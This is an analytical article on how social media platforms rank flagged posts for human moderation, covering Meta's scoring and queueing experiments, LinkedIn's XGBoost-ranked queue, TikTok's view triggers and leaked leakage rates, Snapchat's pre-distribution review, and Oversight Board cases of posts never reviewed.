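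Keeping the highest score makes the ranking easy to explain, because staff can trace a post's position to a particular model. But it discards the other scores, so a post with fairly high scores from five models ranks no higher than a post with one such score. The highest of many uncertain estimates is also more likely than the others to be too high, so a large collection of unreliable models could fill the queue with false alarms. The system also adds a margin for uncertainty, so reviewers see some posts mainly because decisions on them will improve the estimates.

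Meta updated the multipliers every five minutes and gave older decisions less weight. Avadhanula and colleagues give the example of racist abuse of Black footballers after the 2021 European Championship final, when users posted emojis that were harmless in other contexts. Retraining a classifier would have taken too long, so staff wrote a rule that combined the emojis with talk of football and a measure of sentiment. The system could learn from reviewers' decisions how much weight to give the new rule, and reduce that weight once the abuse died down.

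Meta tested the system against WPIE in August 2021, in markets that included Indonesian, Turkish, German, Hindi and Burmese. With the same reviewer capacity, the new ranking raised the total integrity value of reviewed posts by 13%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the new ranking was probably better, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that WPIE would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match it, or roughly 390 full-time reviewers at 2,000 hours each.

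This is much better evidence than the company's 2020 figures because it comes from a live comparison, but it has several limits. WPIE also ranked posts for review, so the test doesn't show how either system compares with chronological review. Integrity value counts predicted views, so a measured gain depends partly on Meta's own forecasts. Avadhanula and colleagues don't report whether prevalence or wrongful removals changed. They also don't explain why reviewers in the WPIE group handled about 1.18 million jobs, compared with 0.96 million in the other group.

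Makhijani and colleagues had warned that such experiments are hard to run in a review operation, because reviewers work on several queues and a change to one affects the others. Avadhanula and colleagues don't say how they dealt with this. They also excluded the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets, which Meta withdrew partway through the test because of world events. The Taliban captured Kabul during the test. The results are therefore least informative about crises, when the order of review may be especially important.

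### How a threat to one person fares

An invented example illustrates the choice of score. Three posts are waiting for review: spam, a call to violence that is going viral, and a threat against one private person.

| Post | Violation probability | Severity | Predicted views | Probability × severity × views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.95 | 1 | 200 | 190 |
| Viral call to violence | 0.10 | 10 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
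| Threat to a private person | 0.50 | 10 | 300 | 1,500 |

If the platform ranks by violation probability alone, reviewers see the spam first, then the threat, then the call to violence. If it multiplies probability, severity and views, the order is reversed. The threat is second in both cases, but its position is less secure than this suggests.

A real queue would also hold thousands of other posts. Ranking by violation probability alone puts every post with a probability above 0.50 ahead of the threat, including all the obvious spam. The product rule moves the spam behind the threat, but a mild insult with a probability of 0.6, a severity of 1 and 3,000 predicted views scores 1,800 and still ranks ahead of it. If enough such insults arrive each day, reviewers may never reach the threat.

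The product rule counts 300 views of the threat as 300 separate harms. This is reasonable for a call to violence, since each additional viewer might act on it. But most of the harm from a threat may occur when its target reads it, and the other 299 views may add little. A few more views could also add a lot of harm if one of the new viewers is willing to carry out the threat. In both cases, the total number of views is a poor measure of the harm.

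Under the product rule, the threat would need a severity of about 333 instead of 10 to equal the call to violence. Alternatively, the platform could add a constant to the predicted views, as in integrity value. The two posts would tie if the constant were 12,125, which means treating every post as if about 12,000 more people would see it. To choose these numbers, the platform has to decide how many views of mild abuse it considers as bad as one serious threat to one person, and it can't settle that by building better classifiers.

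The product rule also makes reviewers look less productive. Only 10% of posts like the call to violence would turn out to be violations, compared with 95% of posts like the spam. A manager who judged the queue by the share of reviews that end in a removal would prefer to rank by probability alone, and would leave the call to violence until last. Makhijani and colleagues track the number of jobs that end in enforcement, among other measures, so this temptation is realistic.

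### Three rules for choosing the next post

A post's score can change while it waits, so a platform also needs a rule for using scores to decide which post to review next. The harm a post does while it waits is its *holding cost*, which platforms usually measure in views of rule-breaking content. Queueing theory has two standard rules. The *cµ* rule multiplies a post's current holding cost per hour by the number of such posts a reviewer can finish in an hour, and puts the post with the highest result first. The *cµ/θ* rule instead uses the total holding cost a post is expected to add from now on if nobody reviews it.

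*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) describes three rules from content moderation and proposes a fourth. Two of the four researchers work at Meta, and the work was funded through a research agreement between Meta and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Posts with the highest value go first | Status according to the paper |
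|---|---|
| Violation probability | Deployed at LinkedIn |
| Views in the last period × violation probability | Deployed at Meta |
| Predicted remaining views × violation probability | Considered in the QUEST paper |
| (Views in the last period + capped forecast of remaining views) × violation probability | Proposed by Gocmen and colleagues and tested in simulations |

Gocmen and colleagues say in their introduction that platforms use the first three rules in practice, but when they later describe the simulations, they say only that the QUEST researchers considered ranking by predicted remaining views. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, an earlier version of *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, describe QUEST's queues as ranked by review value, which includes predicted views. But the QUEST researchers themselves, Makhijani and colleagues, list several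 possible formulas, from order of arrival to complex machine-learned scores, without saying which one Facebook used. So there is no clear evidence that Meta ever ordered a live queue by predicted remaining views and violation probability.

The evidence for the rule based on recent views is stronger. Avadhanula and colleagues say their deployed system adapts the *cµ* rule to rank posts by how fast their integrity value is changing. As people see a post, its predicted future views fall, and so does the harm that a review can still prevent. A post losing 5,000 future views an hour is therefore more urgent than an equally severe post losing 50.

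The constant in integrity value doesn't change over time, so it has no effect on the rate of change. If the rule is taken literally, the constant doesn't raise the priority of a severe post with few views, such as the threat to a private person, even though it is meant to protect such posts. Avadhanula and colleagues don't give a formula for the rate, so Meta may protect these posts in some other way, but the constant in the published measure isn't enough to show that it does.

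The *cµ* rule also has weaker support here than in a factory or a call centre. As Makhijani and colleagues point out, proofs that it performs well assume enough staff, a steady flow of work, and costs that are known and rise in a regular way. Facebook had too few staff, and it didn't meet the other two conditions because views can surge and then stop. Even measuring the current rate of views requires choosing a time period. Counts over ten minutes and over a day can rank posts differently, and the theory doesn't specify which to use.

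### When waiting is better

Gocmen and colleagues use a simple example to show what both view-based rules miss. In each period, one text post and one video arrive, and reviewers have time to review only one post. The text post causes 2 units of harm per period for five periods. Half the videos are "BlueVideos", which people stop watching after one period, and half are "RedVideos", which go viral. The two kinds look the same on arrival.

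| Post | Cost in its first period | Cost in each of the next four periods | Total if nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| BlueVideo | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| RedVideo | 3 | 6 | 27 |

A reviewer who ranks posts by current cost picks the new video, because 3 is more than 2. Ranking by expected remaining cost gives the same result, because the video's expected cost is 15, the average of 3 and 27, while the text post's is only 10. Either way, the reviewer checks every video as soon as it arrives and never reaches a text post. The videos then add no cost, but each text post adds 10, so the average cost is 10 per period.

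It is better to wait one period to see whether each new video spreads. Every video now costs 3 while it waits. Half the time, the previous period's video turns out to be a RedVideo, so the reviewer removes it before it can cost another 24, and the new text post costs its full 10. Otherwise, the previous video is a BlueVideo and needs no review, so the reviewer reviews the new text post immediately. The average cost is 3 + (0.5 × 10) = 8 per period, a fifth less than before with the same number of reviews.

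The gain comes from not reviewing BlueVideos. Half of all reviews of new videos prevent a cost of only 3, because the platform can't yet tell which videos are about to go viral. After one period, it knows which ones are worth a reviewer's time.

To turn this idea into a general rule, Gocmen and colleagues compare the decision to review a post to the choice between renting and buying skis, where a skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski can rent by the day or pay once to buy. Leaving a post in the queue is like renting, because it allows some harm each period. Reviewing the post is like buying, but instead of money the platform gives up whatever else the reviewer could have achieved in that time. A post's priority is its current harm plus its expected future harm, assuming the platform can still review it later if it becomes harmful enough.

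In the example, the price of a review is 10, the cost that a reviewer prevents by reviewing a new text post. A new text post has a priority of 2 + 8 = 10. A new video has a priority of 3 + (½ × 10) = 8. The calculation uses 10 because, if the video goes viral, the platform can review it next period at that price instead of suffering the remaining cost of 24. A video that has just gone viral has a priority of 6 + 10 = 16. The reviewer should therefore take viral videos first, then new text posts, then new videos. This order brings the average cost down to 8.

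Gocmen and colleagues prove that this rule's excess cost over the best possible rule grows no faster than roughly the square root of the system's size. In an overloaded queue, total cost grows in proportion to size. If the system becomes 100 times larger, the bound on the excess grows only about tenfold, so the excess becomes a small share of the total. This is useful for a platform with millions of jobs, but the proof assumes that arrivals and reviewer capacity follow stable patterns and that the platform knows the probability of each future path of views.

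### Capping the forecast

Calculating the exact priority for billions of posts would be difficult, so Gocmen and colleagues propose a simpler version. It adds a post's views in the last period to a capped forecast of its remaining views, then multiplies the sum by the probability that the post violates policy. The cap applies to each possible number of remaining views before averaging, which matters when a post has a small chance of becoming extremely popular.

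For example, suppose one post has a 1% chance of getting 10 million more views and will otherwise get 1,000, for an average of about 101,000. Another post is certain to get 20,000. If both are equally likely to break the rules, ranking by predicted remaining views puts the first post ahead. Capping each possible outcome at 100,000 before averaging lowers the first post's average to about 2,000 (1% of 100,000 plus 99% of 1,000), so the second post goes ahead. Capping the average itself would only lower it from 101,000 to 100,000, and the first post would stay ahead. If the first post does start to spread widely, its recent views and its forecast both rise, and it can still move to the front.

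With a cap of zero, only views in the last period count, as in the rule deployed at Meta. With no cap, the score is close to the one based on predicted remaining views. Gocmen and colleagues set the cap at the 99th percentile of total views in their training data, about 9.9 million.

They tested the rule on the daily view histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, using half to train the forecasts and half for the simulated queue. They assigned each video a random violation probability between 0 and 1. About 100 new videos entered the queue in each period, and reviewers could handle between 1% and 20% of them. The capped rule reduced views of rule-breaking videos by at least 3.6% compared with either of the view-based rules, and it needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours to achieve the same result.

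The saving in hours is larger because of diminishing returns. Under any sensible ranking, the last reviews of the day prevent much less harm than the first, so preventing a further 3.6% of harmful views by adding staff would take many extra reviews of low-priority posts.

The results are promising, though they may not carry over to a live platform. The random probabilities make a video's chance of breaking the rules independent of its popularity, a doubtful assumption if some kinds of harmful content spread unusually well. Gocmen and colleagues made it partly because platforms have few complete view histories of violations. Platforms normally remove the violations they find, so they never learn how many views those posts would have had. The YouTube data also record views by the day, whereas a post on Facebook may get most of its audience within hours, so waiting "one period" to review a post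 could do little harm in some settings and a great deal in others.

The advantage held in simulations with synthetic data on ordinary users' posts and when the violation probabilities were inaccurate, but it was smaller for advertisements. When the probabilities changed over time and the starting estimates were poor, the simple version was not enough, and the scheduler had to account for those changes. A comparison with perfect knowledge of future views showed that much of the preventable harm remained, and better forecasts could remove only part of it.

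Like prevalence, the capped score ignores severity. A platform could multiply the score by severity, since the underlying theory allows any measure of harm. But the threat to a private person would still rank low if harm were measured mainly by views. The waiting strategy is also risky, because a threat may do all its harm before its view count becomes useful.

### What Facebook simulated with QUEST

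Makhijani and colleagues built QUEST, a simulator, to test changes that would be expensive or hard to reverse, such as hiring reviewers or training them in new skills. It replays past jobs using their view histories, review times and final decisions, and the reviewers' schedules and skills. Facebook used it for planning, but the published results are simulations, and the plots don't show the real units, to protect company data. The results are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

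One simulation combined ranked and chronological review. For reports that might need urgent escalation, Makhijani and colleagues tested the score

priority = probability of escalation + *α* × a term that grows with waiting time

When *α* is zero, reviewers always take the jobs most likely to need escalation, and an ordinary job may wait past its deadline. As *α* rises, fewer jobs miss the deadline, but jobs that need escalation wait longer. A term like this is a simple way to stop low-scoring jobs from waiting forever, if there are enough reviewers to clear the queue eventually.

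Another simulation scored posts likely to reach large audiences by their predicted views, with extra weight for posts that classifiers identified as about civic matters, health or COVID-19. A fairly low weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible improvement in coverage of these topics, with a modest loss of overall coverage. Raising the weight further brought smaller gains and reduced coverage of other posts more.

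A reviewer may be able to work on several queues, so the system must also choose which queue to draw from. If it always starts with the most important queue, the others may get no attention. Makhijani and colleagues compared this strict order with one that reserved 40% of assignments for a less valuable group of queues. When reviewers were scarce, the strict order produced a higher total review value. With more reviewers, reserving assignments produced a higher total, although jobs in the top group waited longer than under the strict order. The best arrangement can therefore change with staffing, even if the posts and their scores stay the same.

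### Small changes in workload can cause long delays

QUEST's staffing example shows how sensitive waiting times are when reviewers are almost fully occupied. In the example, reviewers in Texas handle one queue, while reviewers in India and the Philippines handle two others. Facebook considers moving one of those two queues to Texas, perhaps because of time zones. The move would leave available reviewer hours at 1,660 but raise the hours spent on jobs from 1,601 to 1,653. Utilization, the share of available time spent on jobs, would rise from 96.4% to 99.6%.

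This seemingly small gain in efficiency raises average turnaround time in the simulation from 189 seconds to 1,343, or from about three minutes to more than 22. The change cuts reviewers' spare time from 59 hours to seven. Jobs arrive unevenly, so reviewers need spare time to clear the backlog from one busy period before the next begins. In the simplest queueing models, the average wait is proportional to utilization divided by the share of idle time. Those models would predict about a ninefold increase here, fairly close to the sevenfold increase in the simulation.

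The queues in this example can keep up with their work, unlike the overloaded ones described earlier. Even so, a ranking can shorten the wait for the most urgent jobs only by making the others wait longer, so the average turnaround time is a poor guide to how long a severe post waited.

Lykouris and Weng argue that the threshold for human review should rise as the queue gets longer, because each extra post delays the others. Under their rule, a post goes to a person only if the expected harm of leaving the decision to software is greater than the estimated harm of delaying other reviews. They estimate the harm of delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. A fixed threshold can send reviewers too many posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones.

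Lykouris and Weng tested the rule in a simulation where reviewer capacity fell by more than three-quarters for a fifth of the time. The rule's losses stayed close to those of an idealised benchmark, while rules that ignored the length of the queue did much worse. The simulation had only two types of post and assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Lykouris and Weng don't report that any platform has adopted the rule. Users might object to it because whether a post goes to a person or gets an automatic decision could depend on how busy the reviewers are.

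## Two other designs: LinkedIn's predicted violations and TikTok's view triggers

LinkedIn and TikTok have described simpler designs than Meta's, which combines severity, audience and violation probability. LinkedIn orders its review queue by violation probability, and TikTok sends a video for another review once it has enough views or a user reports it.

### How LinkedIn scores its queue

LinkedIn used to review flagged posts in chronological order (first in, first out). Abhishek Chandak explained the change in a 2023 post on the company's engineering blog, *Augmenting our content moderation efforts through machine learning and dynamic content prioritization*. Search Engine Journal's *New AI Framework Powers LinkedIn’s Content Moderation* quotes the two drawbacks that LinkedIn saw in the old system. Reviewers spent much of their time clearing the many flagged posts that broke no rule, and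 violations had to wait behind any harmless posts that had arrived earlier. The queue took in hundreds of thousands of items a week.

The queue holds only part of what members post. LinkedIn says on its help page about abusive content that software checks new posts within 300 milliseconds and hides some violations from everyone but the author. Reviewers get posts that look suspicious but fall short of the confidence level for automatic hiding, along with posts that members report.

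The 2023 system scores items in this queue with a set of XGBoost models. XGBoost is an open-source program that builds decision trees. Each tree sorts items through a series of yes-or-no questions and ends in an estimate. XGBoost fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, then adds up the estimates. LinkedIn preferred it to neural networks because the company's data come as tables and violations change a lot over time, according to Mr Branding's *LinkedIn's New AI Filters Posts, Enhancing User Experience With Efficient Content Moderation* (2023).

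LinkedIn trained the models on a sample of reviewers' past decisions and tested them on decisions from a different period, which is sensible when people who break the rules keep changing their methods. It then chose the model with the highest *recall* at extremely high precision. Recall is the share of all violations that a model catches.

When the model is confident enough, the system uses the score to decide the case without a person. It also uses the score to rank the remaining items, with probable violations first and probably harmless posts last. If all violations were equally harmful and all reviews took equally long, this order would find the most violations per reviewer hour. But LinkedIn's rule, as Gocmen and colleagues describe it, doesn't account for severity or views.

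This may matter less on LinkedIn than elsewhere, since its members probably post less incendiary material, according to Social Media Today. LinkedIn says the system frees reviewers for content that needs them because of its "severity and ambiguity". The automatic decisions save reviewers some time, but the ranking doesn't direct that time to severe or ambiguous posts. An ambiguous post with a score near 0.5 waits behind every post with a higher score, even one whose likely violation is minor.

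### What LinkedIn's figures leave out

LinkedIn, as quoted by Social Media Today, says the system decides about 10% of queued content automatically, makes those decisions with better precision than a typical reviewer, and reduces the average time to catch a violation by about 60%. At launch, it covered posts and comments in the feed.

The comparison with reviewers probably favors the software, because it decides only the tenth of the queue where it is most confident, while a typical reviewer also has to decide the hard cases. A fair comparison would have reviewers decide the same posts, and it isn't clear from LinkedIn's claim that they did.

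None of the three figures measures recall, which can be low even when precision is very high. Suppose 100,000 items enter the queue in a week and 20,000 of them break the rules. The software removes 4,000 items and clears 6,000, and 99% of the decisions in each group are correct. It wrongly removes 40 items and wrongly clears 60, but it catches only 3,960 of the 20,000 violations, a recall of about 20%. Another 15,980 violations are among the 90,000 items still waiting for a person. If the site also has 10,000 violations that nobody flagged, the software's recall is only about 13%, even though its precision is still 99%.

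According to LinkedIn's help page, the company sends a sample of automatically filtered posts to reviewers to measure precision. That sample can't be used to estimate recall, which requires a random sample that includes posts nobody flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) explains that user reports are no substitute because people under-report many harms, and some who seek out rule-breaking content don't report it.

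The 60% reduction in time to detection also leaves out violations that the platform never catches, and it can occur even if some violations wait longer than before. Suppose ten violations used to take ten hours each to detect. Under ranked review, the eight with high scores take two hours each and the two with low scores take 12. The average falls from ten hours to four, a 60% reduction, even though two violations wait longer. If reviewers never reach those two, they drop out of the calculation and the average falls to two hours, so the figure looks better because the platform missed more violations.

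The figure also measures hours, not views. A post that gets most of its audience in its first hour does nearly the same harm whether a reviewer removes it after four hours or ten. LinkedIn attributes the reduction to the new order of review, but some of it may come from automatic removals, which involve almost no waiting.

Still, LinkedIn's figure is useful because it appears to compare a ranked queue with the chronological one it replaced, whereas Meta's 2021 experiment compared two ranked queues. A reduction this large suggests that ranking by violation probability alone can bring many violations to reviewers much sooner, at least when much of the queue is harmless.

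### How views trigger another review on TikTok

TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation* describes an automated check on upload much like Facebook's. A published video can still go to a moderator if a user reports it or if many people watch it.

TikTok's public statements differ on whether popular videos always get further review. The page on its approach says the software "may" send videos with many views to moderators, while its enforcement guidelines say additional review "will occur" if content gains popularity or someone reports it. Neither gives the number of views. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes internal documents in which the rounds after the first automated check use human moderators only if a video has a certain number of views.

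A trigger like this only separates videos below the threshold from those above it. A continuous ranking compares all waiting items, so a post can move up gradually as its audience grows. Under a threshold of 10,000 views, a video with 9,999 gets no review unless something else brings it to a moderator, even if moderators are free and the video is certain to spread. When many videos cross the threshold at once, the platform still has to choose which to review first, and TikTok's statements don't describe an order for this.

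The view trigger's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the classifier. Suppose the classifier gives a harmful video a violation probability of only 0.001. Under a rule that multiplies probability by views, the video scores 1,000 after a million views and ranks behind a video with a probability of 0.5 and 3,000 views, which scores 1,500. A view trigger sends the first video to a moderator anyway. This gives some protection against the classifier's confident mistakes, but moderators also have to check many popular videos that break no rule.

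### What a view trigger misses

Suppose 1,000 rule-breaking videos pass the automated check, nobody reports them, and moderators review a video as soon as it reaches 10,000 views. Moderators would then review the videos that reach 10,000 views but not the rest.

| Rule-breaking videos | Views each without review | Total views without review | Total views with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 500 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
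| 90 | 5,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| All 1,000 | | 10,900,000 | 1,000,000 |

The trigger prevents about 91% of the views, but moderators see only ten of the 1,000 videos, and the other 990 stay up. This is a good result if the platform wants to reduce prevalence, but a poor one if the 990 include videos in which adults try to contact children, because such a video can do serious harm with very few viewers.

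Lowering the threshold to 1,000 would reduce the total to 550,000 views, because moderators would also remove the 90 videos in the middle group. However, they would also have to watch every harmless video that reached 1,000 views. Of those 550,000 views, 450,000 would be on videos that never reach 1,000 views, so only reports, better automated checks or a still lower threshold could reduce them.

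The example also assumes immediate review. If a video is gaining 50,000 views an hour and a moderator reaches it six hours after it crosses the threshold, another 300,000 people may have seen it by then. A platform can avoid this by predicting which videos are about to spread, as Meta does, or by limiting their distribution until a person has checked them.

### Snapchat reviews videos before wide distribution

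Snapchat does the latter on Spotlight, its public feed of short videos. Snapchat's owner, Snap, says software checks each video before it is recommended and keeps checking while it circulates. Once the video has a certain number of views, a moderator reviews it before it can reach a large audience. In a response to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, Snap described Spotlight and Snapchat's Discover section as "largely" curated or moderated in advance, so there may be exceptions.

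TikTok and Snapchat both use view counts to start a review, but Snapchat distributes a video more widely only if it passes. If distribution stops at 1,000 views until then, a harmful video gets about 1,000 views whether the moderator takes ten minutes or ten hours. The wait therefore adds almost no harm, though the first viewers still see the video.

The delay now falls on people who post permitted videos, and they can lose most of their audience if a video is about today's news. The most urgent videos in such a queue are therefore those that are probably harmless and likely to be popular, much as with posts that a platform has removed by mistake. Holding videos back is also easier where a company decides what to recommend. It can't work the same way for live video, which Snap told Ofcom it doesn't offer.

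### The leakage rates in the TikTok lawsuits

Evidence about what gets past TikTok's moderation comes from lawsuits that 14 US attorneys general filed in October 2024, accusing the company of designing an addictive app and misleading the public about its safety. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) had faulty redactions, so Kentucky Public Radio was able to copy the hidden text. A judge then sealed the complaint, but Allyn and colleagues had read the redacted parts and published TikTok's internal *leakage* rates.

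In its complaint, Massachusetts defines the leakage rate as the percentage of violating content that TikTok doesn't moderate or remove. Each rate below is for one type of violation. The last column gives the smallest sample that would produce the published percentage.

| Type of violation | Leakage rate | Smallest matching sample |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of pedophilia | 35.71% | 5 of 14 |
| Minor sexual solicitation | 33.33% | 1 of 3 |
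| Minor physical abuse | 39.13% | 9 of 23 |
| Leading minors off the platform | 30.36% | 17 of 56 |
| Glorification of minor sexual assault | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| Fetishizing minors | 100% | 1 of 1 |
| Sexual harassment | 33.33% | 1 of 3 |

The complaint lists these rates without sample sizes. All seven match simple fractions, as you would expect if TikTok had checked only a few dozen videos of each type, though larger samples can produce the same percentages. The 100% could come from a single video. The rates are good evidence that serious violations got through, but they may be a poor estimate of how common this was.

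Massachusetts contrasts the rates with TikTok's public figures for April to June 2021. TikTok reported removing 81.5 million videos, 94.1% of them before any user reported them. For violations of its rules on minors' safety, the share was 97.6%. In October 2021, Michael Beckerman, TikTok's head of public policy for the Americas, told a Senate hearing that over 97% of violating content concerning minors "is removed proactively".

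The public and internal figures can both be correct because the public rate, like Facebook's for hate speech, covers only content that the platform acted on. If 1,000 videos break a rule and 357 of them leak, TikTok removes the other 643. If it removes 628 of those before a user reports them, its proactive removal rate is 628 out of 643, or about 97.7%, but it has proactively removed only about 63% of all the violations. Beckerman's wording suggested that the public rate covered all violations. An internal TikTok message quoted in the complaint called the company's metrics "largely misleading" because they left out "the content that we miss".

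TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the Kentucky complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". According to RTÉ's *Internal TikTok documents reveal moderation failures and concerns*, many of the documents are undated, and some of the dated ones are from as recently as May 2022. The rates may therefore describe a system TikTok had changed by the time the states sued. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* adds that other social media companies have similar problems.

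### Whether the order of review caused the leakage

The leakage rates measure moderation as a whole. A video can leak because the software judged it harmless and it never had enough views for another check, which would be a failure of the trigger. But it can also leak because a moderator made a mistake or because TikTok's instructions allowed it. Allyn and colleagues report two problems that a better order of review wouldn't fix: the later rounds of review often didn't consider certain types of content or age-specific rules, and internal policies permitted some material that the public guidelines prohibited.

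New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) likewise alleges a failure of both "automated and human content moderation systems", without separating the two in that claim. To find out how much the order of review contributed, an outsider would need to know whether and when each leaked video reached a moderator, and how many people had seen it by then.

An internal study of videos about suicide and self-harm comes closer to showing this. RTÉ reports that videos which passed two stages of moderation, R1 and R2, averaged 75,370 views before TikTok identified and removed them. The study attributed the wide spread of such videos to both missing and incorrect moderation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger either. The views may also have been very unevenly distributed. The average would be the same if 99 videos had 1,000 views each and one had about 7.4 million.

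TikTok told RTÉ that 99% of the content it removes has fewer than 10,000 views at the time. This doesn't contradict the study, because the figure covers all removals, most of which are probably much easier to detect than a video that has already passed two checks. The figure also leaves out violations that TikTok never removes. Even 1% of 81.5 million removed videos would be 815,000 videos with at least 10,000 views each.

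Another internal presentation put the share of comments that humans moderate at 0.25%. RTÉ concludes that people never review the overwhelming majority of concerning comments, but whether that follows depends on how many comments break the rules. If the figure refers to all comments and 1% of them break the rules, moderators could see at most a quarter of the violations, but if only 0.1% do, they could in principle see all of them.

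Later court evidence shows more about what TikTok's staff knew than about how the company orders reviews. In August, RNZ (2025) reported on a newly unsealed video from the North Carolina case, in which current and former employees worried about the algorithm's effect on young users' mental health. *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) describes records in which employees warned that viewers could pay to see sexual content involving minors. One executive wrote about spending months arguing with colleagues who "didn't think the harms are severe enough". This suggests that TikTok's staff disagreed about how severe the harms were, and a trigger based on views doesn't take severity into account.

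## Harmful posts that were flagged but never reviewed

In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a close-fitting dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The next day, one of Meta's automated systems flagged it. The system looks for posts that may harm people, especially ones likely to go viral, but Meta didn't prioritize the video for human review. A few days later, two users reported it for pornography. Meta didn't prioritize their reports or the appeal that one of them then made. That user took the case to the Oversight Board. On 23 June 2026, about nine months after the video appeared, the Board ordered Meta to remove it.

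According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, the user said the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend had closed her own account, but the person who posted the video kept making sexualized content with her image.

The automatic flag, the two reports and the appeal gave Meta four chances to have someone review the video, but an earlier review might not have led to its removal. When the Board raised the case, Meta's experts examined the video, decided that it broke no rule and only restricted it to adults.

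Meta and the Board disagreed about consent. Under this rule, Meta removes intimate imagery if it is non-commercial and comes from a private setting, the person is at least nearly nude or in a sexual pose, and something indicates that the person did not agree to share it. Meta said a report from the woman herself would have met the last condition, and that without one it had no indication that she was a real person. The Board answered that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default.

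An ordinary reviewer following Meta's guidance would therefore probably have left the video up, perhaps with the age limit. The woman's friend knew the most important fact, but Meta's standard reporting form had no separate category for AI impersonation. Meta also doesn't generally rely on reports from people who say they are acting for a victim, because it can't verify them at scale.

### Five posts and where they dropped out

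The Oversight Board has ruled on several other posts that went unreviewed. *Sudan’s Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* concerns a Facebook video of members of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war, showing a captive whose face is clearly visible. Meta bans the RSF from its platforms as a terrorist organization. *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) includes an Instagram image that someone had manipulated with AI to show an Indian public figure nude. *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* concerns footage of a protest in Serbia. Someone had added text and audio to make it look like a rally in the Netherlands for former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte after his arrest in March 2025.

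Unlike posts that were never reviewed, a video from Haiti did reach Meta's specialists, though slowly. It shows people trying to break into a police cell to get at an alleged gang member. The Board decided the case on 5 December 2023, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Haitian police station video* (2024).

| Post | Posted | Published reach | Where it dropped out | Board's decision |
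|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI video of a woman, Instagram | September 2025 | None | Automatic flag, two reports and an appeal, all without review | June 2026: remove |
| RSF video, Facebook | 27 August 2023 | Fewer than 100 reactions, 50 comments and 50 shares | Four reports and an appeal, all closed without review | April 2024: removal was right |
| AI nude of an Indian public figure, Instagram | No date given | None | Report closed after 48 hours, appeal closed automatically | July 2024: remove |
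| Duterte video, Facebook | March 2025 | About 100,000 views of the original post | Fact-checkers never rated it | November 2025: leave up, with a label |
| Police station video, Facebook | May 2023 | More than 500,000 views | Expert report came after 11 days, removal after eight more | December 2023: restore |

These cases show how a review queue can fail, but not how often. The Board picks cases that raise questions it wants to examine. It took the Instagram video, for example, to assess Meta's approach to AI-generated sexual content. Meta referred the Haiti case itself, and the other four reached the Board because a user reported a post, appealed to Meta and then appealed again. Most people probably give up sooner. The Board is also unlikely to rule on closed reports about harmless posts, which may be the great majority. If Meta closed a million reports unread, the Board would have thousands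 of cases to choose from whether 1% or 20% of those reports concerned real violations, and its published decisions could look the same.

The decisions are still useful because Meta has to explain itself in them. It answered 13 written questions about the Sudan video, some about its ranking models, and gave more detail about that one post than it gives about the whole system on its public pages. All five posts were made before Meta began deploying more advanced AI systems more widely in 2026, so some of these failures may now be less common.

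### Low scores for the Sudan video

Three users reported the Sudan video four times, for terrorism, hate speech and violence. Two classifiers, each covering several kinds of violation, gave it low severity scores, and Meta's systems predicted few views. The reports closed after 48 hours. The video stayed up for about two months, until the Board asked about it. Meta's specialists then found that it broke the rule against supporting dangerous organizations, and Meta removed it. Meta gave the user who posted it both a standard strike and a severe strike, so its penalty system treated the violation as severe even though the classifiers had given the video low severity scores.

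Few people reacted to the post or shared it, so the forecast of a small audience seems to have been about right, and a better forecast would not have helped. The Board was partly concerned about the safety and dignity of a prisoner of war, and the harm to him may depend more on who recognizes him than on how many people watch. In this respect the video resembles the hypothetical threat to a private person in the earlier example. Even with a correct severity score, the video might have ranked below milder posts with much larger audiences.

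Meta told the Board that it couldn't identify what had caused the low score. The models may have seen few examples, because Meta had added the RSF to its list of banned organizations only 16 days before the video went up, or there may be a general shortage of training data from the region. In its response to the decision, *Sudan’s Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* (2024), Meta says it collects such data partly based on how many people are available to label it. A region with few reviewers may therefore have weaker classifiers as well as longer queues.

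The meaning of the low score is also unclear. The Oversight Board's summary describes severity as the likelihood that a post breaks the rules, but its full decision lists severity and likelihood separately. The models may have classified the video as a mild violation or as no violation. Meta's statement that its systems did not detect a violation makes the second more likely.

Whether a score is too low depends on how many posts reviewers can read. In the earlier example, where 1,000 items arrive each day and reviewers read 600, an item in 650th place would be seen if reviewers read 50 more a day. An item in 990th place would require 390 more, an increase of nearly two-thirds, so improving the classifier would be more practical. The Board's decisions don't give any post's rank, so we can't tell how many more reviewers would have been enough for the Sudan video.

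The same uncertainty applies to the Instagram video. Meta's system for detecting harmful and potentially viral posts had flagged it. But Meta did not publish the video's score, and the reports may have ranked below many more urgent ones.

### How reports and appeals close automatically

In the case of the Indian public figure, Meta said that an unreviewed report can close after 48 hours only if the software has not found a high likelihood of a violation. The only exception Meta gave was for child sexual abuse material.

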